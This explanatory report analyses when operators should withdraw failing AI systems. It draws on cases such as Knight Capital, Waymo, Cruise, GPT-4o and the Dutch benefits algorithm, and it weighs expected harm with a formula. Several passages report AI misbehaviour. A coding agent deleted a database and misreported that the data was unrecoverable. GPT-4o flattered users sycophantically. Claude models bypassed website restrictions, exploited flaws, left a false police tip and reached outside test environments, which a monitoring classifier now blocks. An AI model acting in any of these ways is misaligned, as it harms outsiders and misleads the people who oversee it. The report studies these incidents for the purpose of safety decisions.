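Knight used eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. Before August 1, a technician installed new code on seven of them but missed the eighth. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. The old function no longer stopped when an order was filled, because Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and hadn't retested the function. The eighth server therefore made more than four million trades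 from 212 customer orders.

Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the servers went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then began to run the old function too, which, in the SEC's words, "worsened the problem". The SEC did not say in its order how much of the loss this caused.

The technicians' rollback would have been reasonable if the new code had been at fault. They could have disconnected all eight servers from the market without knowing the cause. This service stop would have interrupted customers' trading, but the fault was costing Knight an average of about $10 million a minute. Knight had given its technicians no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

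Knight had also missed an early warning. In the hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error that named the old function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight never handed its trading to people, but a withdrawal can fail in the same way if staff change one part of a system without knowing what the other parts will do. For example, the benefit agency might switch off its model and give the next day's claims to caseworkers while a separate program keeps mailing refusals that the model has already produced. The agency should stop those letters before it switches off the model.

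NATS had a similar difficulty when its engineers tried to restart the flight-plan software. The problem plan was still at the front of the queue, so the software received it again and shut down each time it reconnected. The engineers called the manufacturer more than four hours after the failure began. The manufacturer estimated that it found the solution within 30 minutes.

### Road deaths after September 11

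Users who lose a service, or stop trusting it, may choose a more dangerous replacement. The harm from this displaced risk may never appear in the operator's own incident reports.

The best-known evidence comes from the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when many people drove instead of flying. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) estimated that this switch caused 1,595 road deaths over the next twelve months, six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes.

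Gigerenzer compared each month's fatal crashes with the average for the same month in the previous five years, and added nine to that average because 2001 had already been slightly worse. This gave 1,505 extra fatal crashes, with an average of about 1.06 deaths per crash. Both driving and fatal crashes rose after the attacks and returned to normal about a year later. Driving rose most on rural interstate highways, where people make many of their long trips.

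The estimate of extra road deaths after 9/11 depends heavily on the comparison used. For October to December 2001, Gigerenzer's method gives 317 extra crashes, or about 336 deaths. The University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004) describes an estimate by Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan of 1,018 extra deaths in the three months after the attacks, compared with the number they projected from trends earlier in 2000 and 2001.

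Sivak and Flannagan also doubted that people had simply driven long distances instead of flying. Local roads accounted for 45% of the extra deaths, while deaths on rural interstates were only 1% higher than expected. Stress is another possible cause. The Association for Psychological Science's *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* reports a study that found an increase only in the Northeast, near the attack on New York, and suggested that anxious people had driven worse. But deaths also rose in parts of the Midwest.

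By Gigerenzer's own figures, Americans drove about 2% more over the year than the earlier trend would suggest. A normal month had around 3,000 fatal crashes, so as a rough estimate, 2% more driving at the usual risk would add about 60 a month, or 720 a year, which is about half of the 1,505. Extra driving may well have killed hundreds of people, but it does not explain the full estimate alone, and some of the extra trips may have had nothing to do with flying.

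Displacement also depends on which alternatives are available. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains, but road traffic and fatal road accidents also fell. After the London bombings of 2005, people used the Underground less and cycled more. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) reports 214 additional cyclist casualties over six months, an increase of 15.4%, but no detectable increase in car accidents.

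In all these cases people could still use the transport they feared. A withdrawal removes that option, so more people may switch. An operator should therefore find out what its users would do instead and how dangerous that is.

### When robotaxi riders go back to human drivers

Companies have suspended robotaxi services after crashes, and many of their riders presumably then travel in cars with human drivers. The best evidence on how much risk this adds concerns Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company.

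The main peer-reviewed comparison is Kusano and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives its headline results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group independent of Waymo, published its own comparison in July 2026. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) and Streetsblog's *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) describe it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a third comparison, based on insurance claims.

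| Comparison | Driverless miles | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes |
| IIHS | About 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |

Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, so it matters that the IIHS also found large reductions. Deciding which crashes to count is a harder problem, because human drivers don't tell the police about every minor crash, while Waymo has to report many small ones to the US government. Researchers therefore have to judge which of Waymo's crashes a human driver would have reported. This may help explain why the IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, as Streetsblog notes. *Where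 ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of crash types, deals with the uncertainty by setting upper and lower limits on what counts as reportable.

Comparing mismatched figures can almost hide the difference between autonomous and human driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, close to the 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for US drivers. But the paper warns that its incidents include near misses and software anomalies. The incidents also come from several places, while the mileage covers only California.

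Another objection, raised in Streetsblog's headline, is that human drivers set too low a standard. Their average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. That is a good reason to demand more of robotaxis, but a withdrawal puts riders in cars with those human drivers, so the relevant baseline is the crash rate of the drivers who would replace the robotaxis. Many would be ride-hailing drivers in fairly new cars. The insurance study partly covers this group by comparing Waymo with newer human-driven cars. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

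This evidence doesn't establish whether robotaxis cause fewer deaths than human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. At the national rate, human drivers would have had three or four fatal crashes over that distance, too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo also drove most of those miles after the studies in the table had ended, so they provide limited evidence about its latest software.

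The IIHS figures suggest that withdrawing Waymo's cars could increase injury crashes. Over a distance in which human drivers would have 100 injury crashes, Waymo would have 19. If Waymo stopped and its riders travelled the same distance with human drivers, there would be 81 more injury crashes. If half the travel moved to trains or didn't happen, there would still be about 31 more. The withdrawal would reduce injuries only if human drivers took over less than a fifth of the distance. Switching to cycling or walking could also add injuries, as the London figures suggest.

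This calculation uses averages, and the answer may differ between cities. The IIHS found that Waymo crashed more often than human drivers in Austin. Austin was the newest of the four markets, so chance may explain the result, but the result is still a reason to consider a partial withdrawal before stopping the service everywhere.

### What remains after the system is off

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes how much harm can remain after an organisation withdraws an AI system. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit applications, and the algorithm treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some went bankrupt. In 2021, two years after the authority stopped using the algorithm,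 fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

The algorithm only flagged applications, and it was officials who demanded the repayments. Those demands stayed in force after the authority switched the algorithm off, so somebody had to find each family and correct its case.

The housing benefit agency would face the same work. It doesn't know which refusals were wrong, so it would have to check all 1,200 decisions on weekly earners, made at a rate of 80 a day over fifteen working days. If a check takes as long as a new decision, this would occupy all twelve caseworkers for a week, and they would decide no new claims during that time.

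The system may also have changed data that people and other programs still use. If it saved the overstated incomes in applicants' records, caseworkers could unknowingly repeat its mistakes. The agency might also train its next model on the 600 wrong refusals as examples of correct decisions. To prevent these errors, the agency needs to know which records the system changed and what they contained before.

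AI agents that act on computer systems can destroy data in minutes. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database and told the customer that the data couldn't be recovered. The customer tried anyway and recovered it. In another case, Google's Gemini tool failed to create a folder, didn't detect the failure, and destroyed a user's files by trying to move them into the missing folder. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it couldn't find the files.

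Both agents misjudged the damage they had done, so the people in charge shouldn't rely on the agent to repair it. Vanlightly recommends keeping a log of every operation, earlier versions of the data, and backups that can't be altered. The operator has to set these up before the incident. Even with these, some actions can't be reversed, such as sending an email that someone has already read.

Frimpong suggests that staff can keep using a withdrawn system's categories and thresholds as informal rules, but the evidence is thin. One of the paper's examples is an experimental Amazon recruiting tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Frimpong acknowledges that no public evidence shows whether the tool affected how Amazon's recruiters judged applicants after the company dropped it.

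Changes to forms and procedures are easier to check. If the agency stopped asking applicants for payslips when the system began to look up their incomes, its caseworkers would have to write to every weekly earner in the queue and wait for a reply before deciding each claim.

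## What have organisations done after AI systems failed?

Organisations whose AI systems fail in public rarely hand the work to people. In the best-documented cases, they restored an earlier version, narrowed what the system could do, or stopped the service and left users to find an alternative. People took over mainly where they were already doing the same job alongside the system. Nobody has a reliable count of how often people take over, because incident databases don't record who does the work afterwards.

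### What the incident databases can count

The broadest evidence is in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, by Evgenija Popchanovska and five colleagues. They took 9,705 entries from three databases of publicly reported AI incidents, with one news article for each entry, and used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to list any responses to the incident described in each article. The model found no response in 2,803 entries, and a formatting error removed nine more entries. It then gave each of the remaining 6,893 up to five of 32 labels.

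One label covers restricting a system or its features, and another covers limits on where or how people use it, such as a pause in one country. The table groups these labels with the other main additions to the researchers' list of responses. A record can count in several rows, and each range runs from the lowest to the highest figure across the three databases.

| Reported response | Share of records |
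|---|---|
| A court, the police or a regulator acts | 33.5–44.6% |
| Someone investigates the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Someone restricts the system or its use | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation, or limits on sales | 12.6–15.8% |
| Training, hiring or support for people | 10.8–16.5% |
| The organisation denies responsibility | 3.3–4.4% |

Restrictions therefore appear in roughly 1,340 to 1,740 of the 6,893 records. None of the 32 labels covers people taking over a task. If the housing benefit agency switched off its model and called in caseworkers, its record would probably get a label for the restriction and possibly one for training and support.

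The count also misses operators that leave a system on and say nothing. Some of the 2,803 excluded articles may describe such cases, but others describe no AI incident.

To check the labelling, two people independently labelled 300 of the records. GPT-5-mini's labels matched each person's more often than the two people's labels matched each other. The two people disagreed particularly often about restrictions. At least one of them saw a limit on the system's features in 59 records, but both saw it in only 36. For limits on use, the figures were 56 and 31. The model and the two people had only the names of the labels, without definitions.

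The researchers also traced 17 records in detail and found some errors. The records about CNET, a technology site, had no restriction label even though CNET had paused its AI-written articles. A record about false statements ChatGPT had made about a Norwegian man was wrongly given the label because an article about the case also mentioned that Apple had suspended an unrelated news summary tool.

News coverage also distorts the totals, because lawsuits and fines are reported more often than an engineer's quiet correction. Some incidents have several records, and a promised action counts the same as a completed one. The study did not measure whether any response reduced harm, so evidence on that has to come from individual cases.

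### Rolling back a ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a timeline of the response. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The old version was back four days after the release was complete.

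OpenAI restored the previous version before it fully understood the cause. It suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined badly. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI could act without confirming this because the behaviour had appeared with the update, and the previous version was still available and had already served the same users. Knight Capital's technicians had no such evidence when they removed new code that was working correctly.

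The rollback also removed changes meant to improve the model's memory and give it fresher data. OpenAI's account contains no figures for the harm done in those four days or the harm the rollback prevented.

OpenAI could have avoided releasing the update. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints after the release, including reports that the model had supported delusions. Those complaints were both bad publicity and some of the best evidence OpenAI had that the update was harmful, so the case can't show which of these led the company to roll it back.

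### Restricting a system when nobody takes over

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, cut back its own use of them in 2026. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the models had exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they shouldn't have, and bypassed restrictions to get public data. Some of the websites belonged to government agencies, and on one of these Claude Haiku 4.5 left a police department a false tip about a homicide.

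Anthropic judged these actions less severe than earlier incidents but still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). It also notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

Noticing the problem seems to have taken longer than acting on it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that Claude submitted the tip in July and that the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

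Anthropic had responded more drastically that summer. On July 30 it disclosed three incidents in which models had reached outside systems during security tests, and it blamed a misconfigured test environment run by another company. It paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for "several weeks" and internal tests briefly, according to a news report carried by the US radio station WDEZ. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that Anthropic reassigned some teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual roles.

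Anthropic then added a classifier, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that checks for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This addresses the summer's incidents, but a model that is allowed to use the internet can still submit a harmful form unless its live access is cut off.

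This was a restriction rather than a partial withdrawal, because no employee visits the websites in Claude's place. It protects outsiders but makes the tests less informative. A model that behaves well on imitation websites may behave differently on real ones, and customers could be the first to find out. The suspension covered evaluations, although some of the unintended actions had happened during Anthropic's ordinary internal use.

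When OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, nobody took over its work either. A data breach had exposed users' conversations and payment information. About ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy. According to *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, OpenAI restored the service that spring after correcting several of the violations, while the authority continued to investigate.

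### Taking robotaxis off the road

The robotaxi company Cruise, owned by General Motors, stopped its whole driverless fleet after one crash. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise vehicle, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A review commissioned by Cruise found that the car's software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which pulling out of traffic would normally be the safe response.

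California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. It called the vehicles unsafe and said the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations in every city. It recalled 950 cars to change the software. In 2024 it returned some cars to the road with human drivers, but it never resumed driverless rides for the public. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

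A nationwide stop was a reasonable response to this fault. A car that misjudges where it has hit someone could do so on any street, so closing particular roads wouldn't have avoided the danger. But Cruise could correct the software with an update, so the loss of trust probably did as much as the software to end the business.

Waymo has mostly stopped smaller parts of its service, for shorter periods. In December 2025 a power failure darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. The company paused the service that evening and resumed it the next day. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation, and that the outage had produced more requests than the staff could answer promptly. These staff were Waymo's human fallback, but like the staff entering flight plans at NATS,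 they could handle only the usual number of problems.

On November 11, 2026, Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere, the same day the California DMV banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had driven into a construction zone on November 5. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and a video of this spread widely.

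Waymo had carried passengers on freeways for almost six months after similar incidents on May 18. The ban also followed a June recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). If that recall was meant to keep the cars out of construction zones, it failed, which would justify stopping the rides until Waymo could show that its next correction worked. California will lift the ban if Waymo shows this.

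Waymo said that nobody had been hurt in the recent construction-zone incidents and that its cars hadn't hit anything. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts the company's crash record with the DMV's finding of an "imminent hazard". Both can be true, because the favourable crash comparisons are averages over many kinds of driving, and the largest of those studies collected its data before Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. A low average crash rate also does little to protect road workers if the cars keep entering closed lanes.

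The suspension was narrow. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 areas, and that rides on city streets continued. The company also kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. But this testing doesn't replace the lost rides, so passengers have to accept a slower Waymo trip or travel another way.

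A week later, Waymo stopped its whole Bay Area service because of heavy rain. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) reports that one car blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down elsewhere. Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m., and it was still paused at 3 p.m. The company had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, so fewer passengers and cars were on the road when it stopped. An operator can't prepare like this for a fault it doesn't know about.

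### Bringing staff back

Companies that reverse cuts to customer service staff often keep the AI system. In June 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced a voice bot to answer calls, and the following month it announced 45 job cuts. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank employees, said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

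In August the bank apologised and cancelled the job cuts. It admitted it hadn't properly considered everything relevant to whether it needed the jobs. The employees could stay in their roles, move to another role or leave.

The bank reversed its job cuts, though news coverage presented this as people replacing a failed AI system. It caught the mistake early, while the affected employees still knew the work and many were presumably still there. A year later, it might have had to recruit and train replacements, as Ford did when it rebuilt its engineering expertise.

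In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. Klarna kept the assistant in use alongside the new recruits.

McDonald's switched off IBM's voice-ordering software after testing it at more than 100 US drive-throughs. Customers had posted videos of absurdly wrong orders, but when McDonald's told restaurants in June 2024 that it would end the test by late July, it did not blame any particular failure. Employees already in the restaurants took the orders again, and most McDonald's drive-throughs had never stopped using people.

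CNET could return to human work just as easily because it still employed journalists, who had been writing most of its articles. In January 2023, after reports of errors and unattributed phrasing in CNET's AI-written articles, its owner paused AI article-writing at CNET and other sites. According to *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, CNET eventually corrected more than half of its AI-written stories. The pause may not have lasted, because by February the site was reportedly preparing to use the tool again.

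### Leaving the system on

Google kept its AI Overviews running after a widely publicised failure. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. In May 2024, shortly after their US launch, some advised people to put glue on pizza and eat rocks. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, gave the company's reasons a week or so later in *AI Overviews: About last week* (2024). Reid wrote that many of the worst examples in circulation were fake, and that others came from unusual questions on which there was little serious material to summarise. Google had found content that broke its policies in fewer than one in seven million of the queries that produced a summary.

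Google also made more than a dozen changes. It used fewer forum posts, limited satire, and stopped showing summaries for some kinds of query. Users who made those queries still got the ordinary search results, which needed no extra staff.

The one-in-seven-million figure supports Google's decision less than it seems to. It covers only content that broke Google's policies, and a summary can be wrong, even dangerously wrong, without breaking a policy. Google also did the counting itself. Still, Google was right to compare the number of failures with the number of times people used the system, because a collection of bad screenshots doesn't show how common failures are.

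Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, although the airline's policy didn't allow this. A representative admitted that the answer was misleading and made a note to have the chatbot updated, but the airline refused the refund. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812 and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

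Correcting one answer is sensible if the mistake is isolated. Air Canada would have had to check the chatbot's other answers to know whether it was. Its arguments to the tribunal concerned who should pay, not how often the chatbot was wrong. An earlier version of *When AI Fails, What's Next?* stated that the airline afterwards suspended the chatbot completely, but the later version mentions only the promised update.

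### How often did people take over?

The table compares ten of these responses. The times are approximate and run from the incident, or from the first reports of it, to the main response.

| Case | Time | What stopped | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | 10 days | Access from Italy | Nothing |
| CNET, 2023 | Days to weeks | AI-written articles | Journalists |
| Cruise, 2023 | 24 days | All driverless rides | Nothing |
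| Google AI Overviews, 2024 | About a week | Summaries for some queries | Ordinary search results |
| McDonald's, 2024 | No single incident | Voice ordering | Restaurant staff |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 4 days | The April update | The earlier version |
| Commonwealth Bank, 2025 | About a month | The job cuts | Staff alongside the bot |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Two months or more | Live web access in evaluations | Nothing |
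| Waymo freeways, 2026 | 6 days | Freeway rides | City-street rides |
| Waymo flooding, 2026 | Hours | Bay Area rides | Nothing |

People took over the system's work in two of the ten cases, CNET and McDonald's. Neither organisation had ever stopped doing the same work by hand. The same was true of the Washington Metro, which had a driver in every cab when it gave up automatic driving.

The table covers well-known cases, most of them at large technology companies with very many users, so two in ten is not an estimate of how often organisations return to manual operation. A clinic that goes back to reading its own scans after a software error may never appear in the news. Manual takeovers could therefore be much more common than in the table, especially in small organisations that kept their staff.

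### Did harm, publicity or a substitute decide the response?

The severity of the harm doesn't predict the size of these responses well. Cruise stopped service everywhere after one severe injury, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in five areas although nobody was hurt, and it closed its whole Bay Area service when two cars got stuck. Google kept AI Overviews on after they gave advice that could have poisoned someone.

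A better predictor of how much of a system is withdrawn is whether the operator can isolate the conditions in which it failed. Waymo knew which rides used freeways, and Google could recognise some of the queries that produced bad summaries, so both could restrict their systems in those cases alone. GPT-4o's sycophancy affected conversations on any subject, so OpenAI could not isolate it and replaced the model for everyone.

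Publicity clearly mattered, but how much is unclear. California did not ban Waymo from freeways after the incidents in May, but did within days of the widely shared video in November. The video may have forced the DMV to act, or the DMV may have been more worried by a second set of incidents, which is the reason it gave. Comparing these cases with equally serious unpublicised failures would help, but the databases contain only publicised ones.

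Whether an operator had a substitute best explains how it responded. OpenAI had an earlier model, Google had ordinary search results, and CNET had journalists. Operators with nothing to offer instead stopped the service, which inconvenienced users. They could stop it partly because users had alternatives of their own, such as another taxi or another chatbot.

The housing benefit agency can't rely on any of these. An earlier version of its system would fail too if the payroll data are at fault, it has too few caseworkers to decide every claim, and its applicants can't claim the benefit anywhere else. Its best precedent is probably Waymo's freeway suspension. If the agency can confirm that only weekly earners are affected, four of its caseworkers could decide those claims while the system handles the rest. Unlike Waymo, the agency would then have people doing the work that the system had stopped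 doing.

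## How can the risk of leaving a system on be compared with the risk of withdrawing it?

If an operator can isolate the conditions in which a system fails, as Waymo did with freeways, it can stop using the system in those conditions and keep it running elsewhere. Otherwise, the operator can compare leaving the whole system on with withdrawing it by estimating how much harm the system and the people replacing it would each cause over the same period. If those people are out of practice, a short withdrawal can do more harm than good even when a long one would help. But a small chance that the same fault will keep recurring can justify withdrawing the system at once.

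### Two views of the decision

One view is that an operator should withdraw a system after a serious incident and keep it off until investigators know why it failed. Another is that the operator should choose whichever option it expects to do less harm, whether or not anyone knows the cause.

On the cause-first view, an unexplained failure shows that the operator was wrong about its own system, and any estimate of how soon the system will fail again relies on the same faulty understanding. The FAA kept the 737 MAX flying on an estimate of this kind, and its assumption about pilots was far too optimistic. Every copy of a program also makes the same mistake under the same conditions, whereas twelve caseworkers make different ones. The operator usually saves money by running the system, and an estimate with half a dozen uncertain inputs gives it many chances to reach the answer it wants. A fixed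 rule removes that temptation. Finally, the operator can reverse a withdrawal, unlike a death caused by leaving the system on.

Supporters of the least-harm view point out that a caseworker's mistake hurts a household as much as a program's does, and that people are allowed to work without a full explanation of human error. Under the cause-first view, the machine's failure must be explained, but nobody has to show that its replacement is safer, which is dangerous if the replacement is worse. Based on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's figures, a city that withdrew Waymo's cars after one unexplained crash would probably have more injuries while it waited for the explanation.

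The wait may also be indefinite. With a large AI model, investigators may end up with only a plausible suspicion about the cause, as with GPT-4o's sycophancy. Even knowing the cause doesn't guarantee that the system will return to service. The NTSB explained the Fort Totten collision in 2010, but operators still drove most of Metro's trains manually for another fourteen years.

### Unknown causes, catastrophes and consent

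If engineers find and fix the fault in an afternoon, the two views lead to the same decision. They part over three things.

When the cause of a failure is unknown, a supporter of the least-harm view would estimate the probability that the fault will recur, such as a one in ten chance each day. Such figures are often made up, but the operator doesn't need an exact one. It only needs to judge whether the probability is above the level at which withdrawal does less harm, and that level can be very low. An operator that has no idea why its system failed often can't rule out that the probability is above that level, and in those cases the least-harm view also favours withdrawal.

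Catastrophic outcomes are harder to handle this way, because a record of normal operation contains little information about disasters that haven't happened. After a million uses without a disaster, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of uses) gives an upper limit of about three disasters per million uses, with 95% confidence. That limit is reassuring if the worst outcome is a late payment, but if a failure could kill 1,000 people, it still allows for about 3,000 deaths per million uses. The operator would then need some other reason to leave the system on, such as a protection layer that has always been independent of the fault.

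Comparing expected harm also means treating a one in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths as equal to one certain death. Many people would consider the chance of 1,000 deaths worse, since a society can recover from single accidents and learn from them. An operator can give extra weight to the largest harms, but it can't work out how much from incident data. Fear of catastrophe is also not always a reason to withdraw a system. NATS thought that having people enter flight plans in bulk would itself create an unacceptable safety risk.

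The third disagreement is about consent. A sum of expected harm doesn't show who bears it. Waymo's riders choose to get into the car, but road workers in a closed lane have no say. A withdrawal that left the number of injuries unchanged could still be right if it moved the risk from the workers to people who had chosen to travel. Public agencies also have a political reason to care about this. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2025) warns that officials who use algorithms might face serious public resistance.

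But benefit applicants haven't agreed to wait weeks for an out-of-practice caseworker either. If it has enough staff, the agency could let each applicant choose between an automated decision now and a caseworker's decision later. For that choice to be meaningful, the agency would also have to tell applicants how often the system and the caseworkers get claims wrong.

The least-harm view is the better guide to most incidents, provided the operator's estimate includes the possibility that the fault will recur. The cause-first view is safer when a failure could be catastrophic and nobody can put a credible limit on how likely it is.

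### A formula for the comparison

The harm that a withdrawal prevents, minus the harm it causes, is:

**(s − h) × V × T − C − U − D**

- s is the system's expected harm per use if it stays on.
- h is the human baseline, also per use.
- V is the number of uses per month, and T is the length of the withdrawal in months.
- C is the cost of the changeover, including mistakes made while switching over and back.
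- U is the harm from unserved demand, meaning work that nobody does or that people do late.
- D is displaced risk.

If the result is positive, withdrawal does less harm. All the terms need the same unit, so the agency would have to decide how many weeks of delayed rent money are as bad as one wrong refusal. People will argue about that figure, but leaving delay out counts its harm as zero. An undecided claim can't be wrongly refused, so the agency should subtract those avoided errors from U.

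The formula shows why a partial withdrawal suits the housing benefit agency. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 40 weekly earners a day and caseworkers would wrongly refuse eight. Giving caseworkers only those claims would prevent 32 wrong refusals a day without creating a queue. A full withdrawal would prevent the same 32, plus some of the system's errors on other claims, but most applicants would join a queue. The agency would need evidence that those other errors were common before withdrawing the system fully.

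### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An AI system handles a million uses a month. The operator expected about one harm per million uses, based on tests of the system and on similar systems. The system causes a harm within its first 200,000 uses.

One harm in 200,000 uses is a rate of five per million, but a single incident is too little evidence to replace everything the operator knew before. Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine the two. The operator describes its earlier belief with a gamma distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a rate. It has two settings, called shape and exposure, which work roughly like a number of harms already seen and the number of uses in which they occurred. Here the shape is 1 and the exposure is 1 million. The operator adds the new harm to the shape and the new uses to the exposure:

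(1 + 1) ÷ (1 million + 0.2 million) = 1.67 harms per million uses

Staff in good practice would cause 1.25 harms per million uses, so they would be safer than the system. But these staff are out of practice and would start at 2.0. Suppose they improve exponentially, so that after t months their rate is:

h(t) = 1.25 + 0.75e^(−t/τ)

The time constant τ (tau) is how long the operators take to close about 63% of the gap. They match the system after 0.59τ. Until then, the withdrawal adds harm every day, and afterwards it starts to offset that harm. The added harm is fully offset at the time T after withdrawal when 0.75τ(1 − e^(−T/τ)) equals 0.42T, which is about 1.32τ.

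If τ is three months, staff match the system after a little under eight weeks, but the withdrawal has to last about four months to break even.

| Length of withdrawal | Expected harms with the system on | Expected harms with people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.67 | 1.89 | +0.22 |
| 2 months | 3.33 | 3.59 | +0.26 |
| 4 months | 6.67 | 6.66 | About zero |
| 6 months | 10.00 | 9.45 | −0.55 |
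| 12 months | 20.00 | 17.21 | −2.79 |

A brief withdrawal would be a mistake here, because the operator would rely on its staff while they were performing worst and switch the system back on once they had improved. If the staff had kept in practice, the withdrawal would prevent harm from the first day.

The table assumes that people can do all the work and that the changeover, queues and displaced users cause no harm. If a badly managed changeover caused half as much harm as an incident, the break-even point would move from four months to almost six.

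How fast staff improve is a guess, because most research on skill decay measures how people lose skills rather than how they regain them. The system's true rate of harm is also very uncertain. After one incident, it has a 90% chance of lying between 0.3 and 4.0 harms per million uses. The system has a 44% chance of being safer than practised staff, and a 31% chance of being more dangerous than staff who are out of practice.

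The comparison also depends on how much evidence supports the earlier estimate. Suppose the operator's expectation of one harm per million had come from ten harms in ten million uses. The same incident would raise the estimate only to 11 ÷ 10.2, or 1.08 per million. The system would still be safer than practised staff, so withdrawing it for any length of time would be expected to cause more harm than it prevented. Managers who disagree about withdrawal may therefore be disagreeing about how far to trust the system's earlier record.

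### When the same fault can repeat

The calculation treats incidents as independent events that occur at a steady rate. This is reasonable for occasional slips but poor for a software fault that produces the same failure whenever the same input arrives. The agency's 600 wrong refusals probably came from one such fault, so they aren't 600 separate pieces of evidence about the system's general quality, and there is no reason to expect them to stop.

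Suppose there is a 10% chance that the incident in the example came from a repeatable fault, which will cause 20 harms per million uses until somebody fixes it. The system's expected rate is then 0.9 × 1.67 + 0.1 × 20, or 3.5 per million. Even out-of-practice staff would do better from their first day, so the operator should withdraw the system immediately. If the chance were just under 2%, the system's expected rate would equal that of those staff.

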